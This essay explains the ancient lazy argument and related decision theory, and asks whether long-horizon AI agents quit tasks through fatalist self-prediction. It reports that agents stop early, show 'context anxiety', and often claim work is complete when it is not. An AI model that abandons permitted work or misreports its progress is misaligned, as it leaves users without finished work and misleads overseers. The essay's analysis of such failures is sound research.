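# The Lazy Argument and Fatalist Reasoning in Long-Horizon AI Agents

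## What is the lazy argument, and how could an AI agent fall for it?

The lazy argument is an ancient argument that trying to bring about an outcome is pointless, because it will either happen or not happen whatever you do. Greek philosophers named it the *argos logos*, and English writers also call it the idle argument. Critics used it against the Stoics, who held that fate governs every event, arguing that if the Stoics were right, they had no reason to do anything.

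The same reasoning may matter for AI agents, which are programs that work towards a goal by taking a series of actions and reading the results. An agent that can forecast its own behaviour might predict that it will fail, treat the failure as settled, and stop trying. Agents do sometimes stop early. In one case, a language model running a simulated vending-machine business announced that the business had closed. Any link between fatalist reasoning and such cases is so far a conjecture.

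### Cicero's patient

The best-known version of the lazy argument comes from Cicero's *On Fate*, which The Logic Museum publishes in Latin beside an English translation. In it, a sick person wonders whether to call a doctor.

1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover, whether or not you call a doctor.
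3. Either you are fated to recover or you are fated not to.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero says the argument is called lazy because anyone who gave in to it would "live a life of absolute inaction". Bailly points out in *Brennan Chapter 16*, a set of course notes on Stoicism, that it applies to almost any future event, not just illness. Bailly adds that it gives a reason to avoid any action that takes effort or resources, since spending them would make no difference if the result is coming anyway.

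The lazy argument doesn't depend on fate. Cicero observed that you can replace "it is fated" with "it has been true from all eternity" and the rest follows as before. A program with no views about destiny could therefore reason this way, starting only from "Either these tests will end up passing or they won't." The Stoic Chrysippus answered that a patient's call to the doctor may be as fated as the recovery, but an unsound argument can still mislead people, and perhaps programs.

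In everyday speech, fatalism is an attitude of resignation, but philosophers usually use the word for the view that nobody ever has the power to act differently from how they in fact act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*. The lazy argument best fits a third sense, given in the same encyclopedia's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, that the future is inevitable and nothing we do can shape it. Determinism is the view that earlier causes fix every event, including each choice. It does not by itself imply that choices have no effect. For example, a thermostat helps keep a house warm even if earlier causes fix everything it does.

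The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* notes that parts of the world could be highly predictable even if determinism were false. Language models, for example, often pick their words partly at random, yet someone who has watched a few hundred runs of an agent may be able to guess how the next one will end, and the agent may be able to guess too.

### How a language-model agent works

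A language model takes in text and produces more text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program, usually called a harness, that carries out actions for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with instructions and a list of tools. The model then produces either a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, or a message to the user. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the text and sends all of the text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message to the user, which ends the turn.

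The basic loop has no separate check that the job is done. A final message ends the turn whether or not the message is true. So the agent can stop on any pass through the loop, even if it never mentions stopping in its reasoning.

The context window is the text that the model can take into account at once, and its size is limited. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. It holds the request, the agent's earlier actions and their results and, on many recent models, the reasoning that the model wrote before each action. When the window is nearly full, the harness can compact it by replacing the history with something shorter. The full record of one attempt at a task is called a trajectory, so after compaction the model works from a condensed version of its trajectory. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-horizon agents, explains that a harness can carry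 a long task through a short context by summarising aggressively.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) ran 17 models on tasks in a computer terminal and reports an average of 239 rounds of action and 88.9 minutes per run. Suppose an agent had a 1% chance of stopping prematurely on each round, independently of the others. It would get through a ten-round task about 90% of the time (0.99 to the power 10), but a 239-round task only about 9% of the time. Real agents do not stop at a constant independent rate, but a tendency too slight to notice on short tasks could still keep an agent from finishing long ones.

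### Where a forecast of oneself can enter

Self-prediction, an agent's forecast of its own actions or of its own success, could affect this loop by three routes.

The most obvious way an agent could fall for the lazy argument is through its explicit reasoning. Before its next action, the model may write that the last four repairs failed and a fifth is unlikely to work. If the harness keeps that reasoning in the context window, at round 60 the model still reads the pessimistic sentence it wrote at round 50.

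Anthropic describes something close to this in an engineering post on long-running coding agents. Some models show "context anxiety", wrapping up early as they approach what they believe is the limit of their context window. The effect was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and largely gone in the later Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 is also one of the models that Anthropic gives a count of their remaining space after each tool call. The count may contribute to the behaviour, though this is a guess. Context anxiety is not yet the lazy argument, because a model that expects to run out of room, even wrongly, can still treat effort as something that matters.

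An agent could also fall for the lazy argument through its planner, a component that compares possible actions by simulating what would follow each of them. To judge the first step of a fifty-step repair, the planner has to assume something about the other forty-nine. It can assume that the agent will carry on competently, or it can simulate the agent as it really behaves, including a tendency to give up around step thirty. On the second assumption, the first step achieves nothing because the repair is never finished, so the planner recommends not starting. The simulation may be accurate, but it predicts failure only because the agent tends to quit, and the planner then recommends quitting before the first step. Not every agent has such a planner. Codex, for example, has a tool for writing and updating a plan, but the tool only maintains a to-do list and doesn't simulate outcomes.

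The last route doesn't require the agent to state a forecast. Language models first learn to continue text. If the record reads like the log of a failing project, the most likely continuation may be another failure, or an apology and a sign-off. The model in effect predicts what an agent with this record would do next, and then does it. Whether models actually behave this way has to be tested, and later training may weaken the tendency.

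### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

An example shows the mistake a fatalist agent would make. An agent is moving a company's code to a new version of a payment library. The change broke forty tests. The agent has fixed thirty-one, nine still fail, and most of its budget is unspent.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. For a program it might be a number that the program reports, or the number that best fits its choices. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, written with a vertical bar. Let S stand for "all forty tests end up passing", and suppose that

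P(S | continue) = 0.6 and P(S | stop) = 0.

Suppose too that agents like this one usually abandon such jobs, so that the agent's credence that it will continue is only 0.25. Its overall credence in success is then

P(S) = 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.15.

Both 0.15 and 0.6 are correct, but an outsider betting on the run should use 0.15, while the agent needs 0.6 to decide whether to continue. If success is worth 100 and continuing uses resources worth 10, then continuing is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 and stopping is worth 0. But an agent that uses 0.15 for both options will value continuing at 0.15 × 100 − 10 = 5 and stopping at 15, so it will stop. This agent is following the lazy argument because it assumes that its effort doesn't affect the chance of success, which makes stopping look better whenever continuing uses any resources.

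This mistake is much easier to make in words than with the numbers written out. "This run will probably fail, so there is no point in going on" sounds reasonable, but the first half is based on the 0.15 overall chance of success, and the second half should be based on the 0.6 chance if the agent continues. The agent's own expected quitting also accounts for 75 points of the 85% chance of failure.

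In this example, the conditional probabilities also measure the effect the work would have. A good deal of decision theory concerns cases where conditional probabilities don't measure an action's effect.

### Four kinds of stopping

Suppose the agent stops with nine tests still failing. An observer sees a final message and an unused budget, but these could have quite different causes.

The agent writes that upgrades like this usually end unfinished, that this one will too, and that further edits will not change that. Its figure for how often such upgrades end unfinished may be accurate, but it may have made a fatalist inference, which means treating the chance of success as the same whether or not one makes the effort, when effort does change it.

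Or it may have made a mistaken forecast by wrongly estimating what effort would achieve. For example, the agent reads the error messages, blames a bug inside the library that it cannot change, and gives up, when in fact one wrong setting causes all nine failures. This agent did compare working with not working, but its estimate was wrong. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished also makes a mistaken forecast, since it estimates that more work would add nothing.

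A stopping habit is a trained or imitated tendency to end work early that isn't based on a forecast. The agent saves its thirty-first repair and writes a summary because the records it learned from tend to end that way at about that point. Training can change how long an agent keeps working. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on records of different lengths. Agents trained on the shortest records stopped too soon, and those trained on the longest sometimes kept changing working solutions until they broke them.

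Finally, the agent may be justified in stopping because it correctly judges that further effort is not worthwhile. In a variant of the example, the nine tests must contact a bank's server, and the agent has no permission to do so. It checks for a permitted alternative, finds none, reports the problem and stops.

| Kind of stopping | Agent's estimate of success if it continues | Agent's estimate if it stops | True chance if it continues |
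|---|---|---|---|
| Fatalist inference | 15% | 15% | 60% |
| Mistaken forecast | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| Stopping habit | no estimate made | no estimate made | 60% |
| Justified stopping | about 0% | 0% | about 0% |

*SkillHorizon* (2026) describes a document-processing task that required 81 pages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after finishing 11 of them, before any compaction had taken place. It had used 172 of its 1,715 allowed tool attempts, so it did not stop because it ran out. But these figures are equally consistent with a fatalist inference, a mistaken forecast and a habit.

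One way to judge whether an agent was right to stop is to see what happens when similar runs continue. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, did this with two sets of long engineering tasks, AutoLab and FrontierSWE. They matched each run that ended early with other runs of the same model on the same task that had similar scores at that point and were still going. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained an average of 4.8 more points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE, so stopping early gave up points on average. Some individual stops may still have been right, and continuing is only justified if the extra points are worth the machine time.

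It is harder to tell the unjustified kinds of stopping apart. One can ask the agent to forecast its chance of success if it continues and if it stops. Equal forecasts suggest a fatalist inference. If continued runs do well, a low forecast for continuing suggests that the agent misjudged its chances. An agent with a stopping habit might forecast a 60% chance of success if it continues and stop anyway. But the numbers and reasons a model gives can have little to do with why it stopped.

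A stronger test changes the information the agent has. The tester first tells the agent, truthfully, that runs which continue from this point succeed six times in ten. If the agent stopped because of a mistaken forecast, it should now carry on. The tester then tells a fresh copy only that agents abandon most runs of this kind, leaving the success rate of continued runs unchanged. This gives a sound reasoner no reason to change course, but a fatalist one becomes more likely to stop because it bases its decision on its estimate of the overall chance of success, which has fallen.

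If an agent stops out of habit, neither message should affect when it stops. It should instead follow surface cues, such as having just handed in a piece of work. Zheng and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Agents tended to stop right after a graded submission, including submissions that had not improved their score, and the current score did not predict stopping. On AutoLab, agents claimed the work was complete in 86.7% of the stops they chose themselves. An agent that thought its efforts futile would more naturally say so. Either a habit or a false belief that the job was finished would explain a completion claim, and we cannot tell which from the claim alone.

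## Why does "it is already settled" not make effort pointless?

The ancient philosophers who answered the lazy argument disagreed about where it goes wrong. Aristotle denied that the future is settled. Carneades accepted that statements about the future are already true, but denied that their truth forces anything to happen. Chrysippus accepted that fate settles everything, but still thought a sick person should call a doctor.

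All three faced a version of the argument that starts from truth rather than fate. Every statement is either true or false, which philosophers call the principle of bivalence. So either "You will recover" or "You will not recover" is true now, and was true ten thousand years ago. Nobody can change the past, so nobody can change which one was true. But then nobody can change whether you recover either, so there is no point in deliberating about it.

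### Is it already true?

Aristotle's example, in *On Interpretation*, is a sea battle that may or may not take place tomorrow. He thought it obvious that deliberating is not futile, because people's decisions affect what happens. His text is compressed, but on the most common reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he gave up bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, for statements of this kind. "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is neither true nor false today, and becomes one or the other tomorrow, depending on whether the fleets fight. "Either there will be a sea battle or there will not" is already true, but neither half is true yet. Epicurus also gave up bivalence, but he refused to accept the either-or statement as well.

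This reply concedes a lot by allowing that deliberating would be pointless if the statement were already true. The fatalist can also get around it easily. In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), the philosopher Michael Dummett pointed out that the fatalist can restart the argument from "Either this statement is going to become true or it is going to become false". To resist this, one would have to hold that talk about the future only ever describes how things are tending now, as when a newspaper announces that a marriage "will not now take place". Dummett expected most people to find this unacceptable. Someone who bets that a couple won't marry in June is betting on what happens in June, however things look today.

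Carneades, a sceptic who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, accepted bivalence but denied that if a prediction is already true, its outcome is out of our hands. One example in Cicero's *On Fate* is "Scipio will take Numantia". Scipio did take the Spanish town, and his taking it made the sentence true, just as it made "Scipio took Numantia" true afterwards. In the same way, your recovery makes "You will recover" true, and the doctor's treatment makes you recover. If you had stayed at home and died, the sentence would have been false all along.

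That seems right, and it is enough to answer a program that reasons from "Either these tests will end up passing or they won't." But Carneades thought that fixed causes, unlike mere truths, would take our actions out of our power. Cicero reports that Carneades considered the lazy argument carelessly reasoned and replaced it with another. If earlier causes bring about everything, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, so earlier causes do not bring about everything. Carneades made an exception for voluntary movements of the mind, which he thought had no earlier or outside cause. He even denied that Apollo could have foretold that Oedipus would kill his father, because nothing in nature yet made the killing necessary. His argument therefore does not help anyone whose choices do have fixed causes.

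### Fated together

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, could not use either reply, because he believed that every statement is either true or false and that earlier causes fix every event. He objected instead to the words "whether or not you call a doctor".

Chrysippus distinguished simple outcomes, which come about whatever you do, from conjoined outcomes, which come about through something else, often an action, that is also fated. He called such events co-fated. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, you can't add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because that is how he will come to have the son. Similarly, if Milo will wrestle at Olympia, it is absurd to conclude that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent, since nobody can wrestle alone. If you are going to recover because a doctor treats you, your call to the doctor is fated along with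 your recovery.

The examples involve a little stronger connection than the case they are meant to explain. Milo cannot wrestle without an opponent, but patients often recover without a doctor. Ronja Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, concludes that Chrysippus must have meant more broadly that an outcome is co-fated with whatever causes it needs in the particular case. If this patient's infection will clear up only with treatment, then the treatment is co-fated with the recovery, even though another patient will recover without it.

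In another set of examples, effort is itself part of what is fated. They come from Diogenianus, an ancient critic of Chrysippus, and Ferreira (2012) translates them in *Is Diogenianus … a Source for Chrysippus' Reply to the Idle Argument?* A cloak's survival is fated together with its owner's care for it, and a man's escape from the enemy is fated together with his running away. In a third example, someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave the ring without a scratch. It would be absurd for him to fight with his hands down as a result, since the prediction was based on how well he guards himself. Ferreira thinks Chrysippus was answering a slightly different objection here, about praise, blame and what depends on us, but the boxer example also applies to the lazy argument. A forecast of success that already takes your effort into account gives you no reason to stop trying, and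 neither does a forecast of failure that already takes your giving up into account.

Chrysippus accepted that effort is pointless where an outcome is "simple", meaning that it will happen whatever anyone does. According to Cicero, his example was "Socrates will die on that day", which has puzzled scholars because they would expect just "Socrates will die", which is true of any mortal. Ferreira describes a dispute about the example between two historians of philosophy. David Sedley takes it at face value. On his reading, even if Socrates had escaped from prison, he would have fallen ill on the road or been caught by guards, and died the same day anyway. Susanne Bobzien objects that this makes the lazy argument work again. If the date of a death can be simple, and nobody can tell which outcomes are simple, a patient may say that perhaps this illness is one of them and not bother with the doctor.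 She suggests that Chrysippus gave no such example, or that his original was only about dying at some time. Ferreira proposes that "simple" and "conjoined" apply to descriptions rather than events, so that a vague description such as "he will die" leaves open how the death comes about, while a more exact one does not.

Bobzien's worry is fair, but fate alone is not enough to raise it. The patient would need some reason to think that this illness kills people whether or not they get treatment, and the fact that the outcome is fated, conjoined or not, is no evidence of that.

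According to ancient reports, Chrysippus also compared people to a dog tied to a cart, which can trot along willingly or be dragged. That sounds like the lazy argument's picture of fate, in which the destination is fixed and the dog controls only how it gets there. The Stanford Encyclopedia says he probably meant only that resisting fate is futile and makes you miserable, because the other reading would contradict his account of co-fated events.

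### "You will recover" and "you would recover anyway"

In modern terms, the mistake is to treat "You will recover" as if it implied "You would recover even if you did not call the doctor." The first sentence is only about what actually happens, so it can be true even if you would not recover without calling. Suppose a patient has an infection that only antibiotics will cure. She calls the doctor, takes the tablets and gets better. "You will recover" was true when she picked up the phone, but "You would recover even if you did not call" was false. Even if determinism is true and earlier causes fixed both the call and the recovery, it can still be true that she would have died without the call.

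This mistake occurs twice in the lazy argument. As Ferreira points out, "whether or not you call" means something different in each of the first two premises. In the first, where the patient is fated to recover, it means that the call isn't needed, and in the second, where she is fated not to recover, it means that the call wouldn't be enough. Neither follows from the patient's fate. A patient who is fated to die, for example, may be fated to die because she won't call.

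The inference is tempting all the same, and Dummett gives the best explanation of why. His example is an argument that he says was very popular in London during the bombing. The siren sounds and you set off for the shelter. A fatalist stops you and says that either a bomb is going to kill you tonight or it isn't. If it is, your precautions will fail, and if it isn't, you don't need them. People said of a particular bomb that it "had my number on it", or didn't, and that precautions were pointless either way. (This is a form of dominance reasoning, choosing an option because it is better in every possible state of the world, which is sound only if the choice does not affect which state obtains.)

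Dummett traces the fatalist's mistake to the word "if". On a loose use of "if", "No bomb will kill you tonight" does establish "If you take no precautions, no bomb will kill you tonight." In elementary logic, for example, an if-sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so a true second part makes the whole sentence true. But on that loose use, "If you take no precautions, a bomb will kill you tonight" may also be true. Both sentences are true if you do take precautions, because their shared first part is then false. So the fatalist's sentence doesn't show that going to the shelter is useless, because it is compatible with the sentence that would give you a reason to go.

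The two sentences do conflict on a stricter use of "if", which concerns what would happen. But on that use, "No bomb will kill you tonight" doesn't show that you would survive without precautions, because you may survive only by taking shelter. The fatalist needs the loose "if" to get from "No bomb will kill you tonight" to "If you take no precautions, you will survive", and then the strict "if" to conclude that precautions are pointless. Dummett preferred to argue with the loose "if" because he thought the strict one was notoriously hard to define.

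Dummett's rebuttal doesn't prove that shelters work. In elementary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" clause is false, so "If I don't wear my lucky hat, a bomb will kill me" is true of anyone who wears the hat, even if the hat gives no protection. Finding out whether shelters save lives requires comparing what happens to people who use them and people who don't. Dummett does show that the fatalist hasn't proved shelters useless, which is all he needs.

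His real subject was whether it makes sense to try to affect the past. He imagines a chief whose young men are away on a lion hunt for six days: two days travelling out, two hunting and two coming home. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, including the last two, when the hunting is over. The objection that the men have already been either brave or cowardly, so there is no point in going on, is the air-raid argument with the tenses changed. If that argument fails to show that taking shelter is pointless, it also fails to show that the dancing is. If dancing on the fifth day is pointless, as most people will think it is, the reason must have to do with causes and not just the fact that the hunt is settled.

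### Is there any point in deliberating?

Alexander of Aphrodisias, an Aristotelian philosopher who wrote around AD 200, applied the lazy argument to deliberation. If earlier causes fix everything we do, he argued, then after deliberating we are bound "to do what we would have done if we had not deliberated", and we gain only the experience of having deliberated. He compared a person in such a world to a fire that heats, a stone that falls and a cylinder that rolls down a slope. He also predicted that people who believed in determinism would give up everything that takes toil and choose easy pleasures, reasoning that what must happen will happen anyway.

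Alexander's point about deliberation repeats the mistake about the doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies on the Stoics' behalf with an example in which you think over a job offer and accept it. Causes from long before your birth may have settled that you would accept, but they did so through your deliberation, and it doesn't follow that you would have accepted without it. Similarly, an ordinary chess program may play the same move every time it is given the same position and settings, but it will often play a worse one if you cut its search short.

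Chrysippus had also used the cylinder, but to argue the opposite. A push starts it, but it keeps rolling because of its shape, and the same push might not move a square block. In Hildebrandt's version, the sight of a chocolate cake is like the push, and whether you eat the cake depends on your character. On this view, fate works through a person's own judgement. Many philosophers still object that nobody chooses the character they start with, which may well matter for praise and blame but matters much less for whether effort has results.

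Hildebrandt reports a harder objection from the philosopher Tad Brennan, who holds that Chrysippus never shows that deliberation has a point. Brennan argues that deliberating makes sense only if we can choose between at least two options, and in a Stoic world only one of them can happen. Hildebrandt suggests that Chrysippus could reply by distinguishing two points of view. From the point of view of fate, only one choice was ever going to occur, but for the person deliberating, both options are possible in the sense that nothing except her own nature stops her from taking either. Her deliberation then has a point, because it is part of how her nature settles the matter. This reply won't satisfy someone who thinks a real choice needs a future that is open in every sense, and it is most convincing when she does not yet know what she will choose.

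Brennan also argues that people cannot know which of their actions are co-fated with the outcomes they want. If a child has fallen into a pond, the child may drown unless you jump in, but somebody else may get there first, or the child may grab a log and reach the shore. Brennan thinks a determinist can't reply that jumping in at least makes the child's survival more likely, because the outcome is already set and nobody can change its likelihood, so laziness becomes a rational choice.

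Hildebrandt suggests the Stoics could answer that choosing what usually works expresses our desire for the outcome and makes sense of our behaviour. This concedes too much, since the parent on the bank wants the child to live, not just to express that desire. A better answer is that likelihood depends on what someone knows. With complete knowledge of the causes, the child's chance of survival might be exactly 0 or 1. The parent doesn't have that knowledge, and given what the parent knows, the child is much more likely to survive if the parent jumps. The same goes for the agent with nine failing tests. Earlier causes may already have fixed whether the tests will pass, but the agent's estimate can still be 60% if it continues and 0% if it stops. Not knowing which actions are co-fated with success is ordinary uncertainty, and people act sensibly under it all the time.

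### Does believing in determinism make people lazy?

Hildebrandt agrees with Chrysippus that the usual versions of the lazy argument fail, but finds a better one later in Alexander's book. It concerns whether believing in determinism is safe when nobody can be sure it is true, not whether determinism makes effort pointless. If determinism is true and you reject it, Alexander says your mistake is only a matter of words, because you will do what you were always going to do. If it is false and you accept it, you may neglect things you could and should have done, believing that they would come about without you. Alexander therefore concludes that it is safer not to believe in determinism.

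The first half of this comparison comes close to being the lazy argument again. It assumes that people in a determined world would act the same whatever they believed, when their beliefs would be among the causes of their actions. Hildebrandt partly repairs it by noting that if believing in determinism makes people lazy, it can do so whether determinism is true or false. On this reading, Alexander doesn't have to refute the Stoics. His argument only requires that ordinary people, who may not follow Chrysippus's replies or may reasonably doubt them, make less effort when they believe that everything is determined. No Stoic reply to this argument has survived, but Hildebrandt suggests that the Stoics might have said that people have a natural drive to act well, or that the benefits of believing in determinism outweigh the risk.

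Survey findings fit Alexander's view that people slacken off if they think everything is already settled. *Automatic or controlled* (2022) cites correlational findings that people who believe in free will do better at work and in their studies. *Free to be Healthy?* (2024) found that they also tend to look after their health more, which is close to the case of Cicero's patient. But succeeding through effort may lead people to believe in free will, so these correlations are weak evidence that the belief makes people try harder.

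Most experiments on how doubting free will affects behaviour copy a 2008 study by Vohs and Schooler. In one part of that study, some participants read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will, and others read a passage from the same book that didn't mention free will. Those who read the argument were more willing to cheat on a test. Later experiments with similar texts reported less helping, more aggression and more conformity. Several of the researchers explained such results in terms similar to Alexander's. *'Irresponsible and a Disservice'* (2013), a critique of this research, quotes some of them as saying that disbelief in free will hints that "exerting volition is futile" and that a deterministic view suggests that "efforts do not matter".

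Other teams then failed to replicate some of the key findings. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, and measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

| Belief | Effect of anti-free-will material (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
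| Free will | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 |
| Determinism | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Fatalism | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.23 |

The material changes what people say they believe, though not by much. An effect of −0.29 would move an average person down to roughly the 39th percentile for belief in free will. The effect was more than twice as large in published experiments (−0.51) as in unpublished ones (−0.23), which suggests that journals had been printing the more striking results. Genschow and colleagues found no evidence that people then behave differently, which is the question that matters for Alexander.

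Hardly any of these experiments measured effort, so it is too soon to conclude that Alexander was wrong. Genschow and colleagues could pool results only on cheating, conformity, punishment and how well or badly people treat others. Learning, which is closer to effort, appears only twice in their list of published experiments, both times from the same paper.

The nearest thing to a replication about effort tested how people respond to their own mistakes. In an earlier experiment, people who had read Crick slowed down less after an error in a reaction-time task, as if they were taking less care to correct themselves. *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* (2020) repeated the experiment with the same task. The Crick text weakened belief in free will about as much as before (by 0.20 to 0.33 standard deviations, depending on the scale), but it didn't change the slowing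 or the participants' overall performance. Slowing down for a fraction of a second is very different from persisting with a hard job for weeks.

A recent set of experiments fits Alexander better. In *Free will and trolley dilemmas*, Andrade, Gamboa and Campo-Redondo (2026) gave Venezuelan students either an adapted version of Crick's text or a neutral one about the brain, then asked what they would do in an imagined emergency. In the emergency closest to Hildebrandt's, a child is drowning in a pond and a rescue would ruin an expensive pair of shoes. All 44 students who had read the neutral text said they would save the child, compared with 38 of the 44 who had read Crick. In another, pulling a lever would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. In the neutral group, 41 of 44 said they would pull it, compared with 33 of 44 in the Crick group. The two groups gave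 similar answers when asked whether they would push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

Andrade and colleagues call this "moral inertia" and think the text made students less inclined to step in. The evidence for this is thin. The drowning-child result rests on six students, all the choices were hypothetical, and nobody checked whether the text had changed what the students believed. The two positive results had p-values of 0.026 and 0.039, and a strict correction for running three tests would require a value below about 0.017.

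It is also unclear what these texts teach people. *'Irresponsible and a Disservice'* argues that the experimenters confused determinism with fatalism and were really studying what happens when people come to believe that their efforts make no difference. If so, the experiments test the lazy argument more closely than their designers intended. But the pooled figures suggest that the texts do little to make people fatalists. In the experiments that used a questionnaire with separate scales for the two beliefs, belief in scientific determinism rose by 0.40 and belief in fatalism by only 0.13, which would move an average person to about the 55th percentile for fatalism. A change that small might not change behaviour, even if convinced fatalists do give up easily.

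## When is "it makes no difference what I do" a sound reason?

"It makes no difference what I do" is sometimes a sound reason for doing nothing. Someone with a cold that no treatment will shorten shouldn't pay for treatment. But the lazy argument reaches the same conclusion about illnesses that treatment would cure. Decision theory, the study of how to choose given what you believe and want, can show where the argument goes wrong.

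The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. This is dominance reasoning, like the air-raid argument, and it fails because studying makes passing more likely.

### The patient's sums

Suppose that recovery is worth 100 to Cicero's patient and that the doctor costs 10.

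| | She recovers | She does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Call the doctor | 90 | −10 |
| Don't call | 100 | 0 |

Not calling is better by 10 in each column. Now suppose that her chance of recovery is 0.9 with the doctor and 0.3 without, and that she is 80% sure she will call. Her overall chance of recovery is then

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

A lazy reasoner uses 0.78 in both rows. Calling the doctor then has a value of 78 − 10 = 68 and not calling has a value of 78, so she doesn't call. The correct comparison uses 0.9 for calling, which gives 90 − 10 = 80, and 0.3 for not calling, which gives 30.

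Of the 78 percentage points in her forecast, 72 come from the possibility that she calls. So the forecast depends mostly on her calling, yet she uses it as a reason not to call. If she follows that reasoning and stays at home, her chance of recovery is only 30%.

The coding agent with nine failing tests gave up because its overall forecast was bad, but this patient gives up with a good forecast, which can lead to complacency. How high or low the forecast is makes no difference to a lazy reasoner, because the same figure appears in both rows and cancels out. An AI agent that knows agents like it nearly always succeed could likewise skip the final checks that explain their success.

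One way to correct the table is to give each row its own probabilities, as above. Another is to make the columns describe things the call cannot affect. If the doctor never makes anyone worse, the same figures mean that 30% of such patients would recover with or without the doctor, 60% would recover only with the doctor, and 10% would not recover either way.

| | Recovers either way (0.3) | Recovers only with the doctor (0.6) | Recovers neither way (0.1) |
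|---|---|---|---|
| Call the doctor | 90 | 90 | −10 |
| Don't call | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Not calling no longer dominates, because it is much worse in the middle column. The totals are still 80 and 30. The original table had no column for patients who need the doctor, the only group for whom the call matters. They appeared as recovering if they called and as not recovering if they didn't.

Dominance reasoning is sound when the choice has no bearing on which column you are in. Effort can also be pointless in a weaker sense, when it helps too little to be worthwhile. In this example, seeing the doctor is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of recovery by more than ten percentage points. A patient whose chance would rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is right to stay at home, but only because she has compared the two chances.

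### Two meanings of "depends"

Decision theorists agree that the states in the columns must not depend on the act, but they disagree about what "depend" means. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes two meanings. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning that you will do the act wouldn't change your credence in the state. It is causally independent if the act doesn't influence it. Evidential decision theory requires probabilistic independence, and causal decision theory requires causal independence.

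The two theories give different formulas for the value of an act A. P is your credence, S ranges over the possible states, and U is how much you value the result.

- Evidential: add up P(S given A) × U(A and S) over all the states.
- Causal: add up P(S) × U(A and S), using only states that A does not influence.

Melissa Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023) uses a watch to illustrate the difference between evidence and causation. Owning a Rolex is evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer.

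For the patient, both formulas give 80 and 30, because calling goes with recovery only through the treatment. The theories disagree when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. According to the textbook, tobacco companies suggested in the 1950s that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose you believed them, and put your chance of cancer at 0.8 if you smoke and 0.2 if you don't. Smoking is worth 1 to you and cancer −10. The evidential value is then −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so by evidential decision theory you should abstain. But abstaining wouldn't remove the gene. A causal decision theorist would say that "it makes no difference to whether I get cancer" is a sound reason to smoke, and would be right if the companies had been right about the gene.

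Some evidential decision theorists think they can agree. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) describes their "tickle" defence, which assumes that the gene can affect your choice only through your beliefs and desires. If you already know that you want to smoke, smoking gives you no further evidence about your genes, so the evidential reason not to smoke disappears.

### Newcomb's problem

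The best-known case that divides the two theories is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted you would one-box.

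| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose you are 95% confident that the forecast is correct. The evidential value of one-boxing is 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000. The evidential value of two-boxing is 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000. So an evidential decision theorist takes one box, and would do so for any predictor with an accuracy above 50.05%. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because your choice can't change what is in the opaque box. However likely you think it is that the million is there, taking both is worth $1,000 more.

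The case for two-boxing resembles the lazy argument. Either the million is there or it isn't, and either way you gain nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind. Simmons (2015), in *Why You Should One-Box in Newcomb's Problem*, develops the comparison using a version with no predictor and prizes of $10 and $100. One button puts $100 in the opaque box and then opens only that box. The other opens both boxes and adds nothing. Since pressing the first button is what puts the $100 there, it would be ridiculous to argue that the opaque box either will contain $100 or won't, and that in either case you get $10 more by opening both. Simmons concludes that in Newcomb's problem too, it is absurd to ignore how the chance of finding the money varies with your choice.

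The button case shows that dominance reasoning needs an independence condition, but causal decision theorists already accept one. They would press the first button, because pressing it causes the money to be there. The example counts against two-boxing only if a prediction depends on your choice in a way that matters as much as causation does.

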